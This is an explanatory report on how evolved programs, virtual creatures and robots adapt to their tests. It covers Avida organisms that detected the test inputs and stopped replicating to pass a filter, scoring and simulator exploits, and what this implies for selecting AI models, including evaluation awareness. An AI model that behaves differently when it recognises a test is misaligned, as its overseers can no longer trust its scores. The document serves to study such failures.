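# Adaptation to the test in artificial life and evolutionary computation, and what it implies for selecting AI models

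## Selection by a test: terms and the basic process

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which a program improves a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with small random changes, testing the copies, and repeating. The candidates may be lens designs, controllers for walking robots or pieces of software. After hundreds of rounds, the population has often become better both at the test and at whatever the designer had in mind, but sometimes it has improved only at the test.

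Researchers have encountered adaptation to the test since at least the early 1990s, in simulated creatures, robots and evolved programs. It also matters for companies that build AI models, since they too produce many versions, test them, keep those that score well and build the next versions from them. Model selection means choosing among trained models, or among the recipes for training them, by their test results.

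### One generation, step by step

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that evolution needs only replication, variation and competition, so it can happen without DNA. In a computer, replication can be as simple as copying a list of numbers, and variation as simple as changing one of them at random. Competition, or selection, means that some candidates leave more copies than others.

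Inheritance is whatever passes from a selected candidate to its successors. For an evolved robot, this is the genome (the list of numbers); for an evolved program, the source code; and for an AI model, the weights, training data and training recipe. A robot's successors inherit a trick that its genome produces every time, but not the luck behind a high score.

*Beyond Speedups* (2026) describes the usual cycle as an initial population followed by repeated evaluation, variation and selection. Suppose a designer wants a robot vacuum cleaner that leaves floors clean, and decides to evolve its controller. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The genome holds three numbers: driving speed, the angle the robot turns when it touches something, and suction power. The designer generates four random genomes, A, B, C and D. Each one steers the robot for ten minutes around the same test room, where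 the designer has scattered 100 grams of dust. A sensor at the mouth of the bin adds up the dust going in. A collects 60 grams, B 30, C 20 and D 10.

Those grams are the score, and the rule that produces them from the robot's behaviour is the fitness function. A common way to pick parents, roulette-wheel selection, gives each candidate a chance in proportion to its score, so on each draw A has a chance of one half, B a quarter, C a sixth and D a twelfth. Suppose four draws give A, A, B and C, so D leaves no descendants. The program then makes four children: an exact copy of A, a copy of A with a slightly wider turning angle, and two children of B and C with their parents' speeds swapped. These four collect 60, 72, 24 and 44 grams. The average has risen from 30 to 50 grams in one generation, although no step in the loop referred to a clean floor.

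Selection pressure is how strongly a candidate's score affects its chance of being a parent, and the designer can tune it. *Resolving the Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) contrasts the roulette wheel with rank-based selection, which uses only the order of the scores. One simple version would give A, B, C and D chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The two methods barely differ with these scores, but they differ a great deal when one candidate's score is far from the others. An extremely high score is often a sign that something has gone wrong with the test.

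### Selection with and without a score

The vacuum cleaner's designer works like a horse breeder, who imposes a human goal by deciding which animals to mate. Most engineering uses of evolution also impose a human goal. They include genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation, recombination and selection, and much of evolutionary robotics, which evolves robots' controllers and sometimes their bodies, often in simulation before anyone builds the robot.

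Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, also uses selection without an assigned score. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes the best-known early example, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray placed one hand-written program in an otherwise blank block of computer memory. The program copied itself, instruction by instruction, into a new location, and both copies then did the same. This continued until the memory was full, when the system began removing the oldest programs to make room. Random copying errors produced variation. Programs that copied themselves faster became more common, and parasites soon appeared, which were short programs that could reproduce only by running the copying code of a longer neighbour.

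Organisms in such a system still have fitness, but researchers calculate it outside the experiment. In Avida, a later platform of the same family, *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) estimates an organism's fitness by growing it alone in a separate virtual dish. During the experiment itself, selection depends only on which organisms leave offspring.

Ray thought this difference was decisive. If organisms cannot reproduce by themselves, the simulator has to select which ones reproduce by a rule set in advance, and Taylor quotes Ray as saying that "such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection". *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes the same distinction. Taylor is more doubtful, because self-reproduction does not by itself let new kinds of interaction evolve, and each run of Tierra eventually reached a state where only neutral changes appeared. The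 distinction is also not always clear. Avida's organisms copy themselves, but its users can speed up the copying of any organism that performs a chosen computation, and one well-known experiment rewarded nine computations of increasing difficulty in this way.

Organisms can adapt to a test only if they face one, so the parasites in Tierra, which faced none, did not defeat any measurement. But a researcher can impose a test on a self-copying system from outside, as happened in Avida, where organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during a separate check.

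### Three ways for a score to mislead

The measured score is the result on the designer's test, here the grams of that particular dust that passed the sensor in that one room. The true score is the average result over all the conditions the designer cares about, here every home where the robot might be used. The designer can only estimate the true score, by testing the robot in more homes. Even the true score counts grams passing a sensor, which is not quite the same as measuring how clean the floor is. There are therefore two gaps, one between the test room and the homes where the robot might be used, and one between the scoring rule and its purpose.

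Test-specific adaptation is an inherited change that raises the measured score without a matching gain in what the designer wanted. The vacuum cleaner can acquire it in three ways.

Suppose a mutation makes the robot drive very fast. Each time it hits a wall, the jolt shakes dust out of the bin, and the robot sucks the same dust up again, past the sensor. It scores 600 grams in a room that held 100. This is a scoring exploit, meaning behaviour that satisfies the scoring rule but not its purpose, wherever the score is taken. How quickly the exploit spreads depends on selection pressure. If this robot replaces A in the original four, the roulette wheel gives it 91 per cent of the draws, and its descendants will very probably take over within a generation or two. Under the rank-based rule, it gets the same 40 per cent that A had.

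Or suppose a certain turning angle happens to take the robot around the one table in the test room and along all four walls. The robot collects 85 grams there but only 25 in a room with different furniture. This is overfitting, which means that success under the particular conditions of the test does not carry over to other conditions.

Test recognition is behaving differently in a test because of something that distinguishes the test from ordinary operation. For example, suppose the designer always scatters chalk dust, because it shows up well, and gives the robot a sensor that can tell chalk from household dirt. A controller evolves that runs the fan at full power when there is chalk and at low power otherwise. If the test room alone decided which genomes were copied, selection would not favor using low power elsewhere. This behavior spreads when something outside the test favors it, for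 instance if the designer also scraps the robots whose batteries wear out first in trial homes. A robot that works hard only on chalk then does well in the test and also preserves its battery in the homes.

The practical difference appears when the designer runs a held-out test, one whose results nobody uses to choose or change candidates. This test might use ten new rooms with new furniture, but the same sensor and chalk.

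| Controller | Score in the test room | Average score in ten held-out rooms | Dust actually gone in ordinary homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 g | 58 g | 57 g |
| Scoring exploit | 600 g | 590 g | 10 g |
| Overfitting | 85 g | 25 g | 25 g |
| Test recognition | 80 g | 78 g | 20 g |

*Invented figures, each for 100 grams of dust on the floor.*

Testing in the held-out rooms reveals the overfitted controller at once. It doesn't reveal the exploit, because the held-out rooms use the same scoring rule. To detect the exploit, the designer has to measure something else, such as the dust left on the floor. Nor does it reveal the controller that responds to chalk, since chalk marks the held-out rooms as tests too. Passing a held-out test is therefore good evidence against overfitting but may be no evidence against the other two problems.

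There is no sharp border between overfitting and test recognition, since both produce a good score that disappears outside the test. A brush that grips chalk well and hair badly is clearly overfitted. One way to tell the two apart is to move the cue, for example by sprinkling a little chalk in an ordinary living room. If the fan speeds up and the robot picks up the hair too, it was already able to clean that room, which suggests test recognition.

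### Two laws, and a warning about words

Social scientists found the same pattern in human institutions. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it was supposed to monitor. Campbell had in mind people with careers and budgets at stake, so Goodhart's more general law fits a population of vacuum cleaners better.

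*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an earlier division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, two of which are easy to see in breeding. In one, a measure can correlate only imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the other, strong selection can push candidates out of the range where the correlation held. For example, the grams of dirt that pass a cleaning robot's sensor track how clean the floor is quite well among robots that drive slowly, but not at all among robots that ram walls.

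Taken literally, though, Goodhart's law is an overstatement. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that, under some assumptions, selecting harder on the measure raises the goal without limit, even as the correlation between the two approaches zero. Under other assumptions, it drives the goal to its minimum. The outcome depends on how the goal and the error in the measure are distributed, which the law leaves out.

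People who work with these systems, including Lehman and colleagues, say as shorthand that organisms "hide" and programs "cheat". Lehman and colleagues also point out that evolution has neither foresight nor intention. None of the vacuum cleaner's three numbers represents a sensor or a plan for fooling one. The dust-spilling behaviour spread only because genomes that led to it left more copies. With AI models, these words are harder to treat as shorthand, because a language model can write, before it answers, that it seems to be under test. Such recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness. But selection among models can favour test-specific behaviour whether or not any model thinks about the test.

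### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of what researchers know about test-specific adaptation comes from case reports, which describe what happened in one system. A good case report establishes that something can happen and often shows exactly how, down to the line of code, but it gives almost no information about how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. They checked the stories with the people who were there, so there is little doubt that the events happened. But they chose the stories for surprise, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each one. Surprises can also be underreported, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the run that worked. Lehman and colleagues judge from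 experience, not from a count, that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select.

In an audit, the auditor checks every result in a finished set against a stricter standard and counts the failures. For example, an auditor might check every program that an automatic repair tool has reported as fixed. The resulting failure rate applies only to that tool and those programs, and it includes only failures that the stricter standard can detect. An audit also does not establish why the failures arose.

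Controlled experiments can identify causes. A researcher can evolve the vacuum cleaner fifty times in one fixed room and fifty times in a fresh room each generation, keep everything else equal, and compare how the winners perform in homes. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, changing the rooms caused the difference. However, only small systems are practical to evolve fifty times, and the size of an effect in them may be a poor guide to its size in a large AI model. The direction of the effect is a somewhat safer guide.

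Theory can predict how much a measured score is likely to exceed the true one, given the number of candidates and the noise in the test. Its conclusions hold whenever its assumptions do, but those assumptions are hard to check. Majka and El-Mhamdi concede that in real settings we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, which are the quantities their theorems are about.

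Observation of AI laboratories, mostly through what they publish about their own models, is the only one of the five that gives direct evidence about the case of most practical interest. It is also the hardest to interpret. Successive models differ in size, data and training recipe at once, so a change in test behaviour has many possible causes. The laboratories also decide what to publish, and they seldom report the candidates they tested and dropped, which an outsider would need to know about to work out how strong the selection was.

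## Digital organisms that hid their replication rate

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tried to stop a population of self-copying programs in Avida, an artificial life platform, from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant and deleted the fast ones. The programs still evolved to replicate faster, because they behaved differently in the test.

### How an organism gets faster in Avida

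An Avida organism is a short program, typically starting at about fifty instructions, that runs on its own simulated processor in one cell of a grid. To reproduce, it sets memory aside, copies its instructions one at a time in a loop and splits off the copy. The copy usually lands in a neighbouring cell and overwrites any organism already there. As in Tierra, programs that copy themselves faster gradually replace the others.

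Covert's (2010) doctoral thesis, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, describes two ways for an organism in Avida to replicate faster. It can copy itself in fewer steps, or it can get more processor time by performing tasks, which are logical operations on binary numbers that the system supplies. Avida allocates processor time in proportion to an organism's "merit". The easiest of the nine standard tasks, such as flipping every bit of a number, double an organism's merit, and the hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit, multiplies it by 32.

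The replication rate is therefore roughly

f = M / G,

where M is merit and G is the gestation time, meaning the number of instructions the organism executes to make one offspring. An organism with merit 10 and a gestation time of 200 replicates at the same rate as one with merit 5 and a gestation time of 100. If the first organism then acquires a task that doubles its merit, and the extra instructions cost it little, it replicates almost twice as fast as the second.

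A given genome nearly always needs the same number of steps to copy itself, so Avida can predict an organism's replication rate by testing it in the separate virtual dish before it joins the population. Covert calls this dish the Test CPU, and it has the same virtual hardware as the main world. Researchers had mostly used it to analyse organisms after an experiment ended, but Ofria used an isolated test of this kind during evolution to decide which mutants could stay.

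### Ofria's three attempts

The experiment was part of research on life at high mutation rates. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues evolved forty pairs of Avida populations, with one population in each pair mutating four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. The team then had the two genotypes compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower genotype won once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring. Wilke said in a Caltech news release that organisms can "trade replication speed for robustness against mutations".

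Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the speed that organisms gain by performing tasks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the rest into the population. Replication rates stopped rising for a while, as expected, but later began to climb again.

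The test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main world varied. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. Detecting the test in this way is much simpler than evaluation awareness in a language model. Avida programs contain conditional instructions, so a mutation can make copying depend on a result computed from the input.

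Organisms that stopped replicating during the test passed because the filter removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents. A rate of zero was not unusual either, since some mutations do leave an organism unable to copy itself. The filter may even have preserved this behavior. If it compared each mutant with its parent's result in the same test, a mutant that lost the behavior would have replicated there, scored higher than its non-replicating parent, and been removed. Lehman and colleagues do not specify which comparison Ofria used.

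As with the chalk-sensing vacuum cleaner, something outside the test favoured the hidden behaviour. Here, competition for space favoured fast replication in the main world. Because the filter selected against genomes that replicated fast in the test, the genomes that spread were fast in the main world but slow in the test.

In his second attempt, Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main world. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. It has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test, and afterwards it gets the extra speed whenever it performs the task. The randomness may have come from the inputs, since a program that performs a task only when the input is odd, for example,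 will do so about half the time.

These organisms no longer distinguished the test from the world. They behaved the same way in both, and some passed their one test by chance. In this report's terms, the first trick was test recognition and the second was a scoring exploit, because the behaviour satisfied the rule (an organism must not replicate faster than its parent when measured) without serving its purpose.

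The third attempt succeeded. Ofria dropped the separate test, tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main world, and eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

### Why occasional performance paid

A small model shows why the second trick could spread. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to Ofria's populations. Suppose that a fraction u of all offspring are mutants and that the system tests only those. Organisms in a certain lineage perform a task with probability q on any occasion, and performing it adds s to a normal speed of 1. If a mutant performs the task during its test, the system deletes it. The lineage then makes copies at an average speed of 1 + sq and loses a fraction uq of them to the test, so its growth relative to a lineage that never performs the task is

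(1 + sq)(1 − uq).

With u = 0.2, s = 1 (a task that doubles speed) and q = 0.5, this is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The lineage grows 35 per cent faster than its competitors despite losing a tenth of its offspring.

| Probability of performing the task (q) | Chance that the lineage's first member passes its test | Relative growth, 20% of offspring tested | Relative growth, 80% of offspring tested |
|---|---|---|---|
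| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 |

*Illustrative figures, for a task that doubles speed.*

When the system tests 20 per cent of offspring, a lineage that always performs the task would grow fastest. But that lineage can never begin, because its first member is a new mutant and the test is certain to catch it. A lineage that performs the task half the time can begin if its first member passes the test once by chance. After that, the system never tests its unmutated copies, and they still replicate faster because they perform the task.

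The weakness of Ofria's second design was that it tested an organism at most once, while an organism that passed kept benefiting. The formula expands to 1 + (s − u)q − suq². When q is small, the last term hardly matters, so performing the task occasionally is an advantage whenever s is larger than u. If the system tested every newborn, u would be 1, and a task that only doubled speed would give no advantage at any q. But Avida's rewards can be much larger. For the task that multiplies merit by 32, s is about 31, and a lineage that performed it half the time would grow about eight times as fast as its competitors even if the system tested every newborn. Continuous measurement in the place where the organisms earned the reward finally stopped them.

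### How good is the evidence?

The account comes from Ofria, who ran the experiment and co-wrote the 2018 collection. It includes no replication curves, evolved genome or count of populations, so it's unclear whether the trick appeared in one run or many. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2001 paper as the research the experiment was part of, but that paper's abstract describes competitions between evolved genotypes and doesn't mention deleting fast mutants. The filter may have been an unpublished side project.

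The science writer Carl Zimmer reported an earlier version of the story in Discover magazine in 2005 after interviewing Ofria, so it probably didn't develop later in response to worries about AI. In Zimmer's version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, which would have reduced them to their unrewarded speed, whereas in the 2018 version they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have passed the filter. Zimmer covers only the fixed inputs, so the 2018 account is the only source for the second and third attempts.

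Ofria's changes to the set-up also provide some evidence about causes. Varying the inputs reduced the problem, as one would expect if the organisms had been responding to the fixed numbers. The evidence that they performed intermittently is weaker, because tracking lineages in the main world would have defeated almost any way of evading a separate test.

Lehman and colleagues collected the story through an open call that made every contributor of a selected anecdote a co-author, which gave researchers a reason to send in their most striking material. Avida was also more likely than most systems to be included. A colleague had suggested the collection more than a decade earlier in Michigan State's Digital Evolution laboratory, which Ofria directed, and also proposed Avida anecdotes. Dusan Misevic, one of the three lead organisers, had worked on Avida at Michigan State. So the inclusion of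 an Avida story doesn't show that such things happen more often in Avida than elsewhere.

My reading is that the first trick very probably happened more or less as described, and that the second is plausible but less secure.

### Later experiments that removed mutants by test

Covert's thesis and the paper that followed it, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), used the same kind of filter for the opposite purpose, to block harmful mutations. Covert, Ofria and two colleagues wanted to know whether such mutations ever help evolution in the long run. Each mutant ran on the Test CPU before entering the population. If it was slower than its parent, the system either restored the parent's genome or mutated the offspring again until an acceptable mutant appeared. Populations without this filter reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations had served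 as stepping stones to better designs.

Covert warns that disabling a class of mutations in Avida can trigger unanticipated responses, and describes several precautions. The system sterilised genomes that copy themselves unreliably, because they produce further changes after the test. Covert also blocked mutations in several ways, with fifty populations for each, so that the result would not depend on the weaknesses of one method. One version allowed any mutation that changed fitness by less than 1 per cent.

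These precautions deal with side effects and untested variation, but do not directly address an organism that recognises the test. That danger was much smaller here, because the filter and the main world both selected against slow replicators. An organism that concealed its slowness from the Test CPU would enter the population and then lose to faster neighbours. Where the system restored the parent's genome, a lineage benefited when the filter caught its harmful mutations. Ofria's filter, by contrast, removed the organisms that the main world favoured. The later work is also easier to check, because *Data from: Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations* (2013) is publicly available in the Dryad archive.

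### Robots that misled their competitors

Evolved robots provide better-documented cases of misleading behaviour. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes simulations of 100 groups of ten robots in a three-metre-square arena. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each time step spent at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. Every robot could also emit blue light that the others could see, and doing so did not directly lower its score. Only eight robots fitted around the food at once, so attracting others to it was a disadvantage.

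The genome set the 30 connection strengths of a simple neural network. Floreano and colleagues varied whether group members were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, along with control runs in which the blue lights were disabled.

In three of the combinations, working lights improved performance. With identical robots and group selection, for instance, 12 of the 20 runs evolved signalling near the food and 8 evolved signalling near the poison. The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals, which tended to emit blue light far from the food. Their groups did worse than groups with no lights. Yet in 17 of 20 runs the robots were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random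 and the light was brightest where they had gathered to feed. Signalling elsewhere then drew competitors away.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They used unrelated robots and individual selection, again with 20 runs of 500 generations. To measure how much the blue light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quadrants, ranked them by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. If those proportions are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the information is

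I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

which is 0 when the light is no guide and 1 when it is a perfect one. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. For a sense of scale, that is about the value if the food lay in the brightest quadrant half the time, in each of the next two a fifth of the time, and in the dimmest a tenth.

The information that the light gave about the food then fell sharply, as robots evolved to emit less light, especially near the food. But it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up beside the food attracted fewer competitors and did a robot less harm.

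Lehman and colleagues add that some robots in these experiments lit up at the food but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. They credit that detail to a personal communication, so it is only as well supported as Ofria's story. The main results come from repeated runs with controls, and they show that selection can produce misleading signals in networks far too simple to plan anything.

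However, the robots hid information from competitors, not from a tester as Ofria's organisms did. Their signalling did not falsify their scores, which accurately counted time spent at the food and the poison. The pressure on the robots to conceal also faded as competitors stopped responding to the light, whereas Ofria's filter deleted any mutant it caught, however many others had already evaded it.

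## Virtual creatures, circuits and robots that exploited how they were measured

Ofria's organisms behaved differently inside the test. Most other reported cases of test-specific adaptation are simpler. The candidate does the same thing every time and gets a high score because of a weakness in the measurement. The weakness can be in the scoring rule, the simulator, the order of the test items or even the room where the test takes place.

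### Scoring rules that rewarded falling over

The best-known evolved creatures appear in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute film by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims. Each creature is a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that drives its joints. Sims evolved the bodies and networks together, in populations of several hundred, for tasks such as swimming and walking. He also released a reel of outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

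The walking score was a creature's average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and then fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. A rough calculation shows why height helped. If a stiff pole ten metres tall topples while its foot stays in place, its centre moves five metres sideways. That averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds, without any muscles, and a pole twice as tall would average twice that speed.

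Sims let every creature collapse before scoring began, so that only creatures that could move themselves earned a score. To do this, he first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. The score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures that evolved were reasonable, standing about 15 centimetres tall and jumping about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that was lowest at the start of the test.

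Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung up into the air and the block that had started lowest finished high above the ground.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes the same kind of problem in a system Taylor and Massey built in 1999 and early 2000 to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs. They scored swimmers by how far the centre of mass travelled, and many populations filled up with creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Hardly anything moves in a random first generation, so one push is enough to win, and often no series of small improvements led from one push to repeated strokes. Sims had dealt with this by giving more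 weight to speed near the end of the test. Taylor and Massey found that this helped, but their populations still got stuck fairly often.

In other runs, creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction. This shifted the centre of mass without any swimming, so Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. They also varied the test from 10 to 50 simulated seconds, but no length could guarantee that a creature would keep swimming after the test ended. They thought a careful enough score could rule out every unwanted behaviour, but writing one would defeat one purpose of the project, which was to describe briefly what they wanted and let evolution fill in the rest. Simple scores sometimes worked, and many of their runs produced proper swimmers, often shaped like snakes.

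### Simulators that gave away energy

A physics simulator moves its objects in short time steps. The simplest way to do this, the Euler method, treats speed and force as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements and large for fast ones. Take a weight bobbing on a frictionless spring, whose energy ought to stay constant. If ω is the rate of bobbing in radians per second and h is the length of a step, the Euler method multiplies the energy at every step by

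1 + ω²h².

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy of a weight that bobs once a second grows by about 4 per cent each second, while that of a weight that bobs ten times a second grows about fiftyfold.

Sims's simulator used this method at first, and Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for typical motion. But some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw the creatures into the air. The system Sims published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

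Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used shorter time steps for bodies with more cells, on the assumption that these bodies were less stable. Robots with only a few cells evolved, so the simulator took long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program corrected the overlap with a strong upward force, which the robots used to vibrate quickly across the ground. The genome therefore partly controlled how precisely the simulator measured the robot. In response, Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

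In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The software should stop the aircraft quickly without straining the machinery or the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

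They worked by applying an enormous force. A computer stores numbers in a limited space, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero. If the largest number that fits is 65,535, for example, then 65,536 becomes 0. The simulator sometimes recorded the enormous force as zero, so it calculated that the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot were under no stress and awarded a perfect score. On a real carrier, these controllers would have been disastrous. Feldt became suspicious because the problem was hard and the scores were nearly perfect from the start. Krcah had a similar clue in the tenfold improvement, but had to watch the creatures to find out what they were doing.

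The commercial physics engine that Taylor and Massey used could not handle very large forces, and creatures sometimes evolved that caused simulation errors to grow until their body parts flew off in all directions. Taylor and Massey added checks that stopped a test when speeds became too high or the engine issued too many warnings. Every engine they tried had some weakness of this kind, and they thought an evolving population would almost inevitably find it.

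### Food, poison, food, poison

A test can also have correct scoring and an accurate simulator but present its items in a predictable order. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new facts without losing old ones. Each simulated animal met several kinds of object, some food and some poison, and received a reward or a punishment when it ate one. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that a network would have to learn the answers during its lifetime rather than inherit them.

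In one experiment, some evolved networks scored very well at telling food from poison, even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour. The experimenters had randomised the correct answers but not the order of the items, so the program always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore get nearly everything right by eating every other item, whatever the items were. When the experimenters randomised the order, this strategy did no better than chance, and the problem went away.

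### Why a corrected score can fail again

Shuffling the items solved the problem for Ellefsen's team, but Krcah's corrected rule led to a new exploit, as Ofria's corrected filter had. A fix also led to a new exploit when William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and it found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next run found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

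One reason for such repeats is that selection only compares the candidates that exist. When a correction removes the best exploit, the next best one only has to beat the intended solutions found so far, and those may be much harder to reach through small mutations. Whether an exploit returns also depends on what the correction removes. Sims's settling period took away the energy stored in a tall body, so height no longer helped. Krcah changed which point on the body counted but left the tall body standing upright at the start. Height still helped, because a long pole can lift its own foot by about its own length just by turning over. Sims scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, so the creature's head would have counted once it dropped below the foot.

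Lehman and colleagues chose these cases for surprise, so they do not show how often corrections fail.

### Thompson's tone circuit

Anything physical about a test on real hardware can affect the score, even though there is no simulator to have bugs. The most famous example is Adrian Thompson's work at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes it in unusual detail.

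The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by loading new settings into its memory. This one had 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A genome of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified the settings for these 100 cells.

The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock, or a resistor and capacitor, to time the incoming wave, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone repeats only every ten-thousandth of a second. A hundred cells therefore had to measure something at least 20,000 times slower than themselves, which many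 people thought impossible.

The population had 50 circuits. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring of parents chosen by rank. The best circuit was expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Each new genome had 2.7 mutations on average. To test a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in a new random order each time, so the trick that worked for Ellefsen's networks would have failed here. Each test took five seconds and the run lasted 5,000 generations, so testing took about two weeks.

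### The circuits that copied their input

An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |.

A circuit scores higher the more its average output differs between the tones. The vertical bars mean that either tone can produce the high output.

The two constants were set to prevent an exploit. A circuit that simply copies its input to its output does nothing useful and should score zero. The tones were square waves, which are high half the time at any frequency, so the two sums should be equal for such a circuit. In practice, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson measured the effect and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, which implies that a copying circuit's readings were about 0.7 per cent higher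 for the slower tone. With both constants at 1, copying earned a small score, and the population got stuck at this local optimum, a design that small changes only make worse.

With these constants, copying the input earned no reward, but evolution could still start from it. At generation 220, the best circuit still basically copied its input, but its output oscillated very rapidly whenever it was high. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and still copied the 10 kHz tone.

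At generation 1,400 the waveforms looked very strange, and at 2,550 they would have seemed absurd to a digital designer, because the cells were no longer acting as logic gates. Each cell is a group of transistors that normally switches fully on or off, but the score didn't require this, and the evolved circuits also used the voltages in between. The output looked clean by generation 3,500, although occasional unwanted spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

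In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had used a cruder score that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. The finer score that let evolution succeed was also sensitive to a difference of less than one per cent in the measuring equipment.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that fixed a randomly chosen cell at a constant value, then released it if performance suffered and otherwise left it fixed. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to look for rare spikes. These tests showed that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered.

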